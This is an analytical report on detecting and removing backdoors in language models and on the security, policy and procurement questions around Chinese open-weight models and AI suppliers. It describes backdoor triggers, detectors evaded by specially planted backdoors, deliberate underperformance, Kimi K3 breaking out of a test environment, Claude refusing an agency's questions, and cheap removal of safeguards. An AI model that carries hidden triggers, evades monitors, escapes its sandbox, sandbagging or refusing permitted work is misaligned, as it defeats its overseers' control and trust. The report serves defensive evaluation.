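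The method worked because the difference between prompts that would and would not trigger the backdoor stood out strongly in these models' activations. In one of the middle layers, it was the largest source of variation among coding prompts. Anthropic cautions that the difference may stand out this much because of how it planted the backdoor.

TrojAI's results give some support for that caution. Probes on the models in its language-model round averaged an AUC of 0.998 when the hidden answer came directly after the trigger in training, but only 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. Detection depended more on how the attacker wrote the training examples than on how often the backdoor worked.

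A probe built from known triggered prompts is even more likely to detect only behaviours planted by one method. It may learn features particular to those examples, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that a different model family, or a backdoor trained to evade a known probe, may not share them. Other researchers found that such probes did not work on models that had learned to mislead people as a side effect of training on human feedback.

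Anthropic's probe also scores prompts, so the insurer could not use it to detect a backdoor in the model on delivery unless someone happened to enter the trigger. The probe would be more useful as an alarm while the assistant is handling claims.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. *Sparse autoencoders*, networks that break a model's activations into separate features, picked out triggered prompts almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, and suppressing other features could stop it. A deployer therefore can't tell from detection alone which part of the model to repair.

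### Ten backdoored models among 100,000

Suppose that a model hub holds 100,000 models, ten of which have backdoors. A detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It would flag nine backdoored models and about 1,000 clean ones, so the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is

9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%.

In a TrojAI round, where about half the models have backdoors, a flag from the same detector would be right 99% of the time.

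If the detectors' mistakes were unrelated, a second detector with the same error rates, run on the flagged models, would still flag about eight backdoored models and ten clean ones. But a clean model with a natural weakness may well trigger both detectors.

For half of the first detector's flags to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. Showing a rate that low would take a test on about 33,000 clean models with no false alarms. TrojAI built only about 9,600 clean models for all its rounds, and most were not language models.

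The insurer wants to know about one model and may already have a reason to distrust the supplier. If the insurer put the chance of a backdoor at 5% before the test, a flag would raise that chance to about 83% and a clean result would lower it to about 0.5%. These figures assume that the 90% detection rate applies to the kind of backdoor this supplier would plant.

The type of detector also affects how much work a flag creates. If trigger reconstruction produces a phrase, the insurer can enter it and see how the model responds, but a flag based on weight statistics doesn't provide an input to test.

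### Cleaning a model without finding the backdoor

A buyer who can't tell which models have backdoors might treat all of them. TrojAI scored such treatments by what it called *fidelity*:

fidelity = (reduction in attack success ÷ original attack success) × (accuracy afterwards ÷ accuracy before).

If a treatment cuts attack success from 90% to 18% and accuracy from 95% to 76%, it removes 80% of the attack success and keeps 80% of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For a clean model, fidelity is just the share of accuracy kept.

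One team reported these results for traffic-sign classifiers. Two of the treatments work while the model is running, one by refusing suspicious inputs and the other by correcting the activations those inputs produce.

| Treatment | Attack success left | Accuracy of backdoored models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Refusing suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
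| Correcting internal activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 or 0.97 (the team gives both) |

Pruning did the most damage to clean models. A buyer who pruned 100,000 models to fix ten would lose far more than they gained. Correcting activations worked much better, but the team had developed that method on 288 similar classifiers, half of which had known backdoors. The insurer has no such collection of backdoored claims assistants.

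In *selective amnesia*, a method from another TrojAI team, the defender trains the model on randomly labelled data until it loses both its proper task and the backdoor, then teaches it the task again from a small set of correct examples. The team reports good results on image and text tasks. A general language model would have much more to relearn, and a few thousand claims could not teach it to write again. Merging the model with clean ones does less damage but only weakens the backdoor.

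A hidden behaviour is easier to remove when the defender knows the trigger. The developers of one trigger-reconstruction method trained the model against the triggers they recovered and cut attack success from 98.7% to 5.8%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can search for changes to the model's internal activations that bring out bad behaviour, then train against those. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that this approach, called targeted latent adversarial training, improved removal in the models tested.

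Trying to remove a backdoor can also make it harder to find, as adversarial training sometimes did in *Sleeper Agents*. If a treatment reduced a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 1%, 100 tests with the trigger would still have a 37% chance of missing it, and the insurer probably wouldn't know the trigger. The insurer should therefore run its detectors before any treatment and keep an untouched copy of the original model. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem.

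### Researchers who search for their own backdoors

Most of these figures come from researchers looking for backdoors that they or their colleagues had planted. TrojAI's tests were blind, but the teams developed their detectors on models that the organisers had made the same way as the test models. A malicious publisher would not provide labelled examples, and it could run published detectors on its model before release. TrojAI researchers designed a way to plant backdoors that evade a common type of trigger search.

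Hidden behaviour that nobody planted would be a better test, but it is hard to find. TrojAI researchers trained simple agents in settings that rewarded them for behaving well at first and turning against their observer later. No agent learned to do this through ordinary training, although the researchers could easily plant the behaviour.

In an *auditing game*, one group trains a model with a hidden objective, and other groups investigate the model without knowing what the objective is. Samuel Marks and others ran such a game in 2025, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applied the format to models that deliberately underperform on tests.

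This is closer to the insurer's position than a competition with labelled examples. The organisers can also give one group only the model's answers and another its weights or training data, which would help a buyer decide what to demand from a supplier. But investigators in a game expect to find something, so they are likely to search longer than a buyer whose model seems to work. If the organisers include some models with nothing planted in them, they can measure how often investigators report a hidden objective that isn't there.

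## Evaluations of models from rival states

For many American buyers, the main reason to suspect a model's publisher is the country it comes from. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, and evaluators have found weaknesses in several of them. These weaknesses seem more likely to come from neglect or Chinese content rules than from sabotage. No evaluator has publicly shown that a Chinese developer planted a backdoor.

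Chinese models are already in wide use. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites a congressional estimate that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models. Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026) reports that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models in August 2026, most of them Chinese. Neither figure measures total use. OpenRouter's customers are people who want a choice of models, and a company may download a model once and then run it for millions of customers.

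### Four worries about a Chinese model

People who distrust Chinese models may have any of four worries, and running the weights on the deployer's own machines removes only some of them.

| Worry | Service hosted in China | Weights on the deployer's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier or its government reads the data | Applies | Mostly removed, unless supplied code or an agent's tools send data out |
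| Censored or slanted answers | Applies | Applies to slant from training, but not to filters in the hosted service |
| Weak resistance to misuse | Applies | Applies, and the deployer has to add its own safeguards |
| A deliberate backdoor | Applies, and the supplier can change the model at any time | Applies, but the supplier cannot change a downloaded copy |

The evidence of data going to China concerns DeepSeek's hosted service. An earlier House investigation found that DeepSeek sends Americans' data there through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated a Chinese military company, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. A downloaded copy of the model does not use that infrastructure. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on a US provider's machines, so its customers' messages go to that provider and not to Alibaba.

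Running a Chinese model locally can even be more private than using a hosted model. When Hugging Face investigated its July 2026 breach, the safety guardrails of leading hosted models blocked its analysis because it involved sending them real attack commands. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, describes how the company then ran the Chinese model GLM 5.2 on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, without sending sensitive data to anyone.

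A model's weights can carry political bias. In *Red Lines*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) explains that Chinese rules require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values" and refuse content that "subverts state power". He argues that the models' ideological alignment with the Communist Party is deepening with each release. Most of the insurer's claims letters would not involve politics, but a travel insurer might have trouble if its assistant treated Taiwan as part of China when working out which countries a policy covers.

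Weak resistance to misuse can hurt the insurer if outsiders can easily redirect its assistant. It can also hurt victims of hacking if criminals can easily get a model to help them, whether or not the insurer uses that model. Discussions of Chinese models often combine these two risks, although only the first is a reason for a deployer to choose another supplier.

### What government evaluators found

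The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and later evaluated Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models. Remler counted three published assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, all released weeks or months after the models.

Remler cites the best-known result from the DeepSeek evaluation, that agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. The ratio could describe rates of 1% and 12%, or of 5% and 60%. If the insurer's assistant received ten letters a month containing hostile instructions, about one would succeed every ten months at a 1% rate, and more than one every month at 12%. An assistant with the 12% rate is clearly worse, but the insurer shouldn't give one with the 1% rate unlimited authority either.

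Results also vary with the test. The success rate of attacks on DeepSeek-R1 differed greatly between the tool-poisoning benchmarks described earlier, and in one of them the rates for models from two suppliers outside China, Mistral and Anthropic, were far apart. A buyer would therefore learn more about a model's resistance to hijacking from testing it than from its country of origin. Poor resistance is better evidence of a careless supplier than of a malicious one, since anyone who can write a message containing malicious instructions can exploit it.

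Evaluators have also measured how useful Chinese models are to hackers. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in November 2026 that NIST had identified a model from Zhipu (also called Z.AI), the developer of GLM, as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. They also cite an American developer's finding that the model could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to Bot Mutiny, somebody reduced the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

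Open weights allow this whatever country they come from. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure. Uren cites separate research from May 2026 showing that safeguards on open-weight models can be removed quickly. The institute also saw Moonshot's Kimi K3 break out of a test environment. Ding and Anderson report in Bloomberg that Kimi, unlike some American models that had escaped their tests, did not try to breach other companies' websites.

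Developers' own disclosures give buyers little help. SemiAnalysis, a US research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have tested more models privately. Without an equivalent count for American developers, it is unclear whether Chinese companies are unusually secretive.

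### Less secure code after a political word

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a request contained words that are politically sensitive in China. This is the published result that looks most like a backdoor, because apparently irrelevant words change the model's behaviour in a harmful way. The behaviour is in the weights, so running the model locally would not remove it.

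Several explanations fit the basic finding, and they predict different results in further tests.

| Explanation | What else a tester should find |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek planted a backdoor | Flaws that an attacker can readily use, concentrated in code for particular targets |
| Political training had a side effect | Refusals or poor work on other tasks after the same words |
| Unusual context distracts the model | A similar decline after odd words with no political meaning, and in models from other countries |
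| The grading was unreliable | A smaller or missing effect when other graders check the code |

The flaws seem more likely to be a side effect of training than sabotage. Chinese law gives developers a reason to train models to avoid certain subjects, and a model that learns to treat a group as objectionable might also do worse work for it. A saboteur would gain little from scattered flaws in unknown places, and would probably choose a trigger that researchers were less likely to test. Still, scattered flaws in a disliked group's software could help hackers who were already targeting that group, and a developer could plausibly deny planting them.

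A tester could compare answers to pairs of coding requests that differ only by one political phrase. If 10% of answers to the ordinary requests and 15% of answers to the political ones contained a serious flaw, the tester would need about 680 answers of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Repeating the comparison with invented place names would help separate a political effect from distraction by irrelevant details, but would not reveal what the developer intended.

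Later summaries make the finding sound broader. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees cited research in which "some Chinese models" wrote less secure code after political references. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes several models whose code depends "on the identity of the user", which sounds more like deliberate targeting. Either way, buyers should check generated code for flaws before running it.

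### The House report of November 2026

The two House committees published their joint report, "Beijing's AI Playbook", on 20 November 2026. They had started work in April by asking where the models came from, how they were trained and how they reached American companies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. Airbnb uses Qwen models to handle roughly 80,000 customer interactions a day and has summarised about 250,000 support cases and calls with them. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families in ways that cost at least $5,000 each in computing and serving. Bot Mutiny reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, which helps explain why such use is hard to track.

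The committees made five findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
2. Cost, customisation and near-frontier performance drive adoption, and the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply training data.
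4. Beijing deliberately uses open-weight releases to make other countries dependent on Chinese models.
5. The risks grow as the models improve, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

The fifth finding matters most to a deployer worried about backdoors, and Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy". He points out that any AI system probably has security risks that are hard to detect. Yeni Şafak notes that the committees did not establish that any of the three companies had suffered a cyberattack or data leak through a Chinese model. The report's classified annex may contain stronger evidence, but buyers can't read it.

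The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. They argue that models are worse because companies can rename them and build them into other products. That makes a Chinese model harder to find than network equipment, but often easier to replace. DoorDash told the committees that it could move most uses to another model almost immediately, although replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. A downloaded model also receives updates from its maker only if the deployer installs them.

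The foreword also cites breaches of South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The model was not a component the banks had bought, so forbidding banks to deploy DeepSeek would not have kept it from the attacker.

Uren's favourite of the 12 recommendations is a national programme to build American open-weight models with public computing resources, shared testing and federal customers. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen also want a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and bans in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. None of this had become law when the report came out.

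### The argument from jurisdiction

The case for avoiding Chinese models doesn't depend on finding a backdoor. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Chinese law lets the state compel a developer to help its intelligence services.
2. The state has a motive to put backdoors in models that foreigners use.
3. A developer could build such a backdoor.
4. A foreign buyer could not reliably detect it.
5. The buyer has safer alternatives.

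Remler cites China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts". He argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse. But the law's existence is not evidence that anyone has used it to alter a model. An order issued after a model's release could affect the hosted service and later versions, but not copies people have already downloaded.

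After the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security. The commerce ministry called the measure discriminatory, according to Zhang (2026), *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, an article in the state-run Global Times. In Zhang's account, neither addressed whether the Chinese state could compel DeepSeek to help it.

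Motive is harder to establish, partly because, by the committees' own account, Beijing has a reason to avoid backdoors. If China wants the world to depend on its models, the discovery of a single backdoor could defeat that aim. Zixuan Li, a product director at Z.AI, has said that companies release open weights partly to win acceptance overseas. But an intelligence service might care less about the companies' sales, and could reduce the risk of discovery by choosing a rare trigger. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* objects that calls for restrictions usually cite security threats "with little to no supporting evidence". This is a fair criticism of the public case, but a lack of evidence is less reassuring when the alleged behaviour is designed to stay hidden.

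The experiments covered earlier are strong evidence that backdoor attacks are feasible, but reaching a particular target is harder because somebody has to get the trigger into that customer's system.

The point about detection applies equally to American models. If no test can distinguish a clean model from a backdoored one, the buyer has to rely on its prior opinion of the supplier, which is why jurisdiction can matter. But a buyer can at least examine the weights of a Chinese open model, which it can't do with a closed American service.

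Whether a safer alternative exists depends on the job. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through a paid service, according to Uren, and a closed service requires the insurer to send its data to somebody else. An American open-weight model would let the insurer keep its data, but might do the work less well. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies will always "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost".

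Some invented numbers show how much the conclusion depends on who the buyer is. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a state-ordered backdoor and a 30% chance that it survives fine-tuning. If the chance that anyone would use it against the insurer is 1%, the combined chance is

0.02 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.006%.

For a possible loss of $10 million, the expected cost is $600, much less than the insurer might save by using a cheaper model. An electricity grid operator might have a 50% chance of being targeted, which gives a combined chance of 0.3%. With a possible loss of $1 billion, the expected cost is $3 million. This calculation supports restrictions for critical infrastructure much better than a general ban. It leaves out the risk that a single backdoored model could fail in hundreds of companies at once, which a government should care about.

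### Security requirements instead of a ban

CNAS (2026) argued in August against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks, and called for more evidence to help government and industry manage those risks. Uren also opposes an outright ban, because the models are cheap and capable and can run on a company's own hardware.

A security standard could apply to every supplier. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks files against cryptographic hashes, accepts only secure file formats and uses overlapping guardrails. Treating proposed actions as untrusted limits the harm that even a backdoor in the weights can do, and it also protects against a careless American supplier.

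A standard can't replace judgement about suppliers when the deployer has to rely on the model's decisions. An insurer can require a person to approve large payments, but there may be no time for approval when a system has to respond to an attack in seconds. A ban makes more sense in that case, provided the replacement is more trustworthy.

The Trump administration has considered a milder measure, requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* describes it as a way to discourage use of the models without new restrictions. Disclosure would help customers who don't know what their products contain, though it would identify only a model's country of origin, not its faults.

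### Suspicion of American suppliers

Chinese officials and commentators have similar worries about American technology. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the chip company Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chips, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Remler reports that Chinese military commentators argued in 2023 that Western models could subtly influence users because their training data reflects Western political values. This argument is close to the American complaint about socialist core values.

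European buyers can make a similar argument from jurisdiction about American suppliers. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that US providers hold abroad. American companies are therefore also subject to legal compulsion, although US courts can hear challenges, and an ally may have less reason to sabotage a European insurer. US agencies have also advised American providers to secretly alter their answers to suspected distillers, a documented case of a government encouraging suppliers to degrade what some customers receive.

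### When a supplier withdraws

A deployer may be more likely to lose access to a model than to find a backdoor in it. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. According to Ding and Anderson, the draft could also limit overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their models.

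Observers had been predicting such a turn since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, but Webster (2026) noted in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that the open releases had continued. The draft may also change before it takes effect. The House committees also report that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements.

American policy can also interrupt the supply of Chinese models. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some operators need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue their service. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, could slip into 2027, and that the gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from about six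 months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing.

This risk is more immediate with closed American models, because a provider can end or restrict a hosted service at once. Anthropic has limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Microsoft (2026) argued in an industry letter that open weights protect customers from being locked into one provider. The argument holds for withdrawal, because the insurer's downloaded copy would still work if Alibaba stopped publishing weights.

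That version would receive no fixes, however, so if researchers later found an easy way to hijack it, the insurer would have to repair it, add outside safeguards or change models. If the insurer kept its own fine-tuning data and a set of test claims, it could train a replacement and compare it with the old model. It could learn how long the change takes by trying it once before it had to.

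## Government procurement rules on AI vendors and model origin

If a government customer forbids a model, a deployer may have to drop it even though it still works and its supplier still offers it. Since 2025, governments have written many rules about AI suppliers, which impose four kinds of requirements. US rules mostly name companies to avoid, while the European Union mainly asks suppliers for information.

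| Demand | What the insurer would have to do | What the rule does little about |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude a named source | Keep one company's products out of its work for the customer | Faults in everyone else's products |
| Disclose origin | Tell the customer whose model it built on | Faults in a model whose origin is known |
| Show evidence of security | Supply documents, test results or audits | Hidden behaviour that no test finds |
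| Control data | Keep the customer's records out of training and out of certain countries | Bad decisions by a model that leaks nothing |

### How the United States excludes a supplier

The main US tool is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). It created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from several agencies who judge whether a supplier to the government is a national security risk. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) and Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025) describe the procedure:

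1. Anyone inside or outside the government can refer a supplier or product to the council.
2. The council reviews public and secret information. It may recommend excluding the supplier from purchases, removing its products from government systems, or both. It doesn't publish the recommendation.
3. The council notifies the supplier, which normally has 30 days to reply.
4. The Secretary of Homeland Security can adopt the recommendation for civilian agencies, the Secretary of War for defence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies.
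5. The government publishes the resulting order. The supplier has 60 days from notice of the order to appeal to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

Contractors must then carry out the order if their contracts include a standard clause, FAR 52.204-30. According to Mayer Brown (2026), they must check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders at least every three months, and the clause also binds their subcontractors. If an order might affect them, they must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they have supplied or used anything it covers. According to Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain*, a contractor that finds something covered has three business days to report it and ten to say what it is doing about it.

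The first order under this procedure concerned Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company. According to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), the order took effect on 11 July 2025, but the intelligence director's office did not publish it on SAM.gov until 18 September.

### The order against DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01 against DeepSeek on 24 July 2026 and published it on 20 October. The July date appears on the signed order, which Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes at length. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* instead dates the order to 26 June, and The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) dates it to 19 October, when DHS released the notice.

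Civilian agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, including through approved-product lists and online marketplaces. They must also remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) points out that the third-party wording is in the removal requirement but not the purchasing ban. On a literal reading, an agency could buy a product built on DeepSeek but would then have to remove it immediately. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, advises contractors to look for third-party products too, including any from subcontractors.

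Most of DHS's reasons concern DeepSeek's hosted service. DHS cites the company's servers in China, the Chinese government's access to private infrastructure, the personal details DeepSeek collects when people open accounts, and the sensitive information federal employees might type into prompts. None of these applies to a downloaded copy on an agency's own machines. DHS also wrote that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", but the research it cites for this concerns flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app rather than the models. CyberScoop adds that some of the privacy concerns would also apply to American models.

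Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to ask for an exception. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) lists what a request needs, including the product's name, a justification such as harm to a critical function, and any other steps the agency would take to reduce the risk. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication. The agencies presumably had the order in July, but a contractor that first read about it in October was too late to ask its customer to apply. DHS will review the order every year.

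The Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) and the Director of National Intelligence have issued their own orders against DeepSeek, without giving reasons. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that both are narrower than the civilian order, and that only the civilian order extends to products developed using DeepSeek implementations. The agencies with the most sensitive systems therefore have the narrower orders, though other laws also restrict what they can use. A contractor that serves both civilian and defence customers might have to remove a product from its civilian contracts but not its defence contracts.

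### A US product trained on text from a DeepSeek model

Suppose the insurer also processes claims for a civilian federal agency, under a contract with the standard clause. Its assistant is built on an American base model, but the vendor of its claims data had a DeepSeek model write 1,000 of the 10,000 example decisions. The insurer must decide whether its assistant is a product "developed using DeepSeek implementations".

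If an implementation means a working copy of DeepSeek's model or software, the assistant contains none, so the order doesn't cover it. But "developed using" could also refer to how the vendor and insurer made the product, and the vendor used a DeepSeek model to make it. For several kinds of product, whether the order applies depends on which reading is used.

| Product | Covered on the narrow reading? | Covered on the broad reading? | Does the agency's data go to China? |
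|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts to DeepSeek's hosted service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Runs a downloaded DeepSeek model on US machines | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cloud platform that offers a DeepSeek model among many others | Only that option, probably | Perhaps the platform | Only if DeepSeek hosts the model |
| American model fine-tuned on DeepSeek's answers | No | Yes | No |
| American model trained on web text that includes some DeepSeek answers | No | Yes, if taken literally | No |

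The third row matters because American technology companies, including Snowflake and Vercel, use DeepSeek's models in their services, according to Mint's *US bans DeepSeek AI from government systems*.

The narrow reading fits DHS's reasons better, since the insurer's assistant sends nothing to China. The broad reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "developed using", but at its limit it would cover most new models, because the web now contains a lot of text from DeepSeek's chatbot. DHS can't have intended that, but its wording doesn't make clear where between the last two rows coverage ends.

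The risk depends on how the vendor ran the model. If it used DeepSeek's hosted service, the claims in its prompts went to China, and removing the assistant now would not undo that. If it ran a downloaded copy, no claims left its machines. The remaining worry is that the assistant picked up some trait from DeepSeek's text, though the experiments on subliminal learning suggest this is less likely when the two models are built on different base models.

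If the broad reading is right and the vendor tells the insurer on a Tuesday that it used DeepSeek, the insurer's report is due on Friday. The insurer would be sensible to report the doubtful case and ask the contracting officer for a written interpretation in the same letter. It could then have people rewrite the 1,000 examples and fine-tune again. It should start from the original American model, because an assistant that had already learned from DeepSeek's text would still be a product developed with it. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples is a small job, so replacing the text may cost less than arguing about whether the rule applies. A company that had distilled its whole model from DeepSeek would not have that option.

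### Other US rules on AI suppliers

Congress also legislated against DeepSeek by name in the 2026 defence authorisation act, which became law in December 2025. One section requires the Director of National Intelligence to write standards that require the removal of DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors run. AGORA's *Prohibition on Use of DeepSeek on Intelligence Community Systems* reproduces the text. The act also directs the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its own systems and to draw up a security framework that requires evidence about the AI it buys.

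The listing of Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models, works differently. Under Section 1260H of an earlier defence act, the Pentagon publishes a list of "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States, and the June list includes Alibaba (Federal Register, 2026). Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from contracting with listed companies, and a year later it will also be barred from buying their goods and services through others. A contractor that builds on downloaded Qwen weights could then face the same question as the insurer. The listing doesn't stop private companies such as Airbnb from using Qwen, and it isn't a finding about the models. DLA Piper (2026) advises companies to watch for sanctions based on the list, and notes that a listed company can ask for reconsideration.

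Two memoranda from the White House budget office deal more with data and documents. Under M-25-22, from April 2025, agencies must stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and should favour American AI. Under M-26-04, from December 2025, agencies buying language models must ask vendors for documents such as a model card and an acceptable-use policy.

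The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, proposed a contract clause on AI. According to a post on the law blog network LexBlog, the draft restricted AI "controlled by non-U.S. entities", required contractors to report incidents within 72 hours, and barred them from training models on government data. It would also have limited their freedom to refuse certain analyses. A restriction on all non-US AI would apply equally to French and Chinese models. ExecutiveGov reports that by October 2026 GSA had added provisions requiring contractors and subcontractors to protect government data that large AI models process.

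BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek* counted at least 17 states with some form of government ban on DeepSeek, starting with Texas in January 2025. Most of the bans concern devices and networks. Virginia's order forbids state contractors to use DeepSeek on state equipment, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The insurer could apparently still serve Virginia with an assistant built on DeepSeek, provided the assistant ran on the insurer's own machines. Lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas proposed bans that would also cover other Chinese models.

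### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon has also used supply-chain law against an American developer, Anthropic, which signed a $200 million contract with it in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the department wanted to use Claude models for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. President Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Polsinelli's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* describes a six-month phase-out.

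Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful (August 2026) | Upheld, 2–1 (25 September 2026) |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority; yes, according to the dissent |
| Free-speech claim | The court found unconstitutional retaliation | The court rejected the claim |

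The FASCSA designation didn't go through the council. A companion provision of the act lets an agency head exclude a supplier from that agency's own purchases, and the designation applies only to Pentagon contracts (Mayer Brown, 2026).

The government's case was about reliability. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports two pieces of evidence for it. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that one possible operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The judges asked only whether this concern was reasonable, and they resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

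Anthropic argued that FASCSA covers only malicious suppliers and that the Pentagon had less drastic options. It also claimed violations of its rights to free speech and due process. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. According to the same account, Anthropic later resolved the refusals that the court cited.

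In a brief supporting Anthropic, 17 former national security officials argued that the Pentagon had made its decision before doing the review the law requires. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he issued the formal determination. The officials also warned that developers would hesitate to adopt safeguards the Pentagon might dislike.

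The majority has a point that an unreliable component can endanger an operation whatever its supplier intends, and a deployer planning for failure would reason the same way. But nearly every AI developer trains its own models, updates them and sets terms of use, so those practices alone don't distinguish a risky supplier from an ordinary one. Anthropic's specific refusals are better evidence of risk. They might justify ending the contract, but the designation also bars defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, and whether ending the contract would have been enough was in dispute. The case differs from the supplier attacks described earlier because Anthropic stated its limits openly and the court did not rely on any hidden behaviour.

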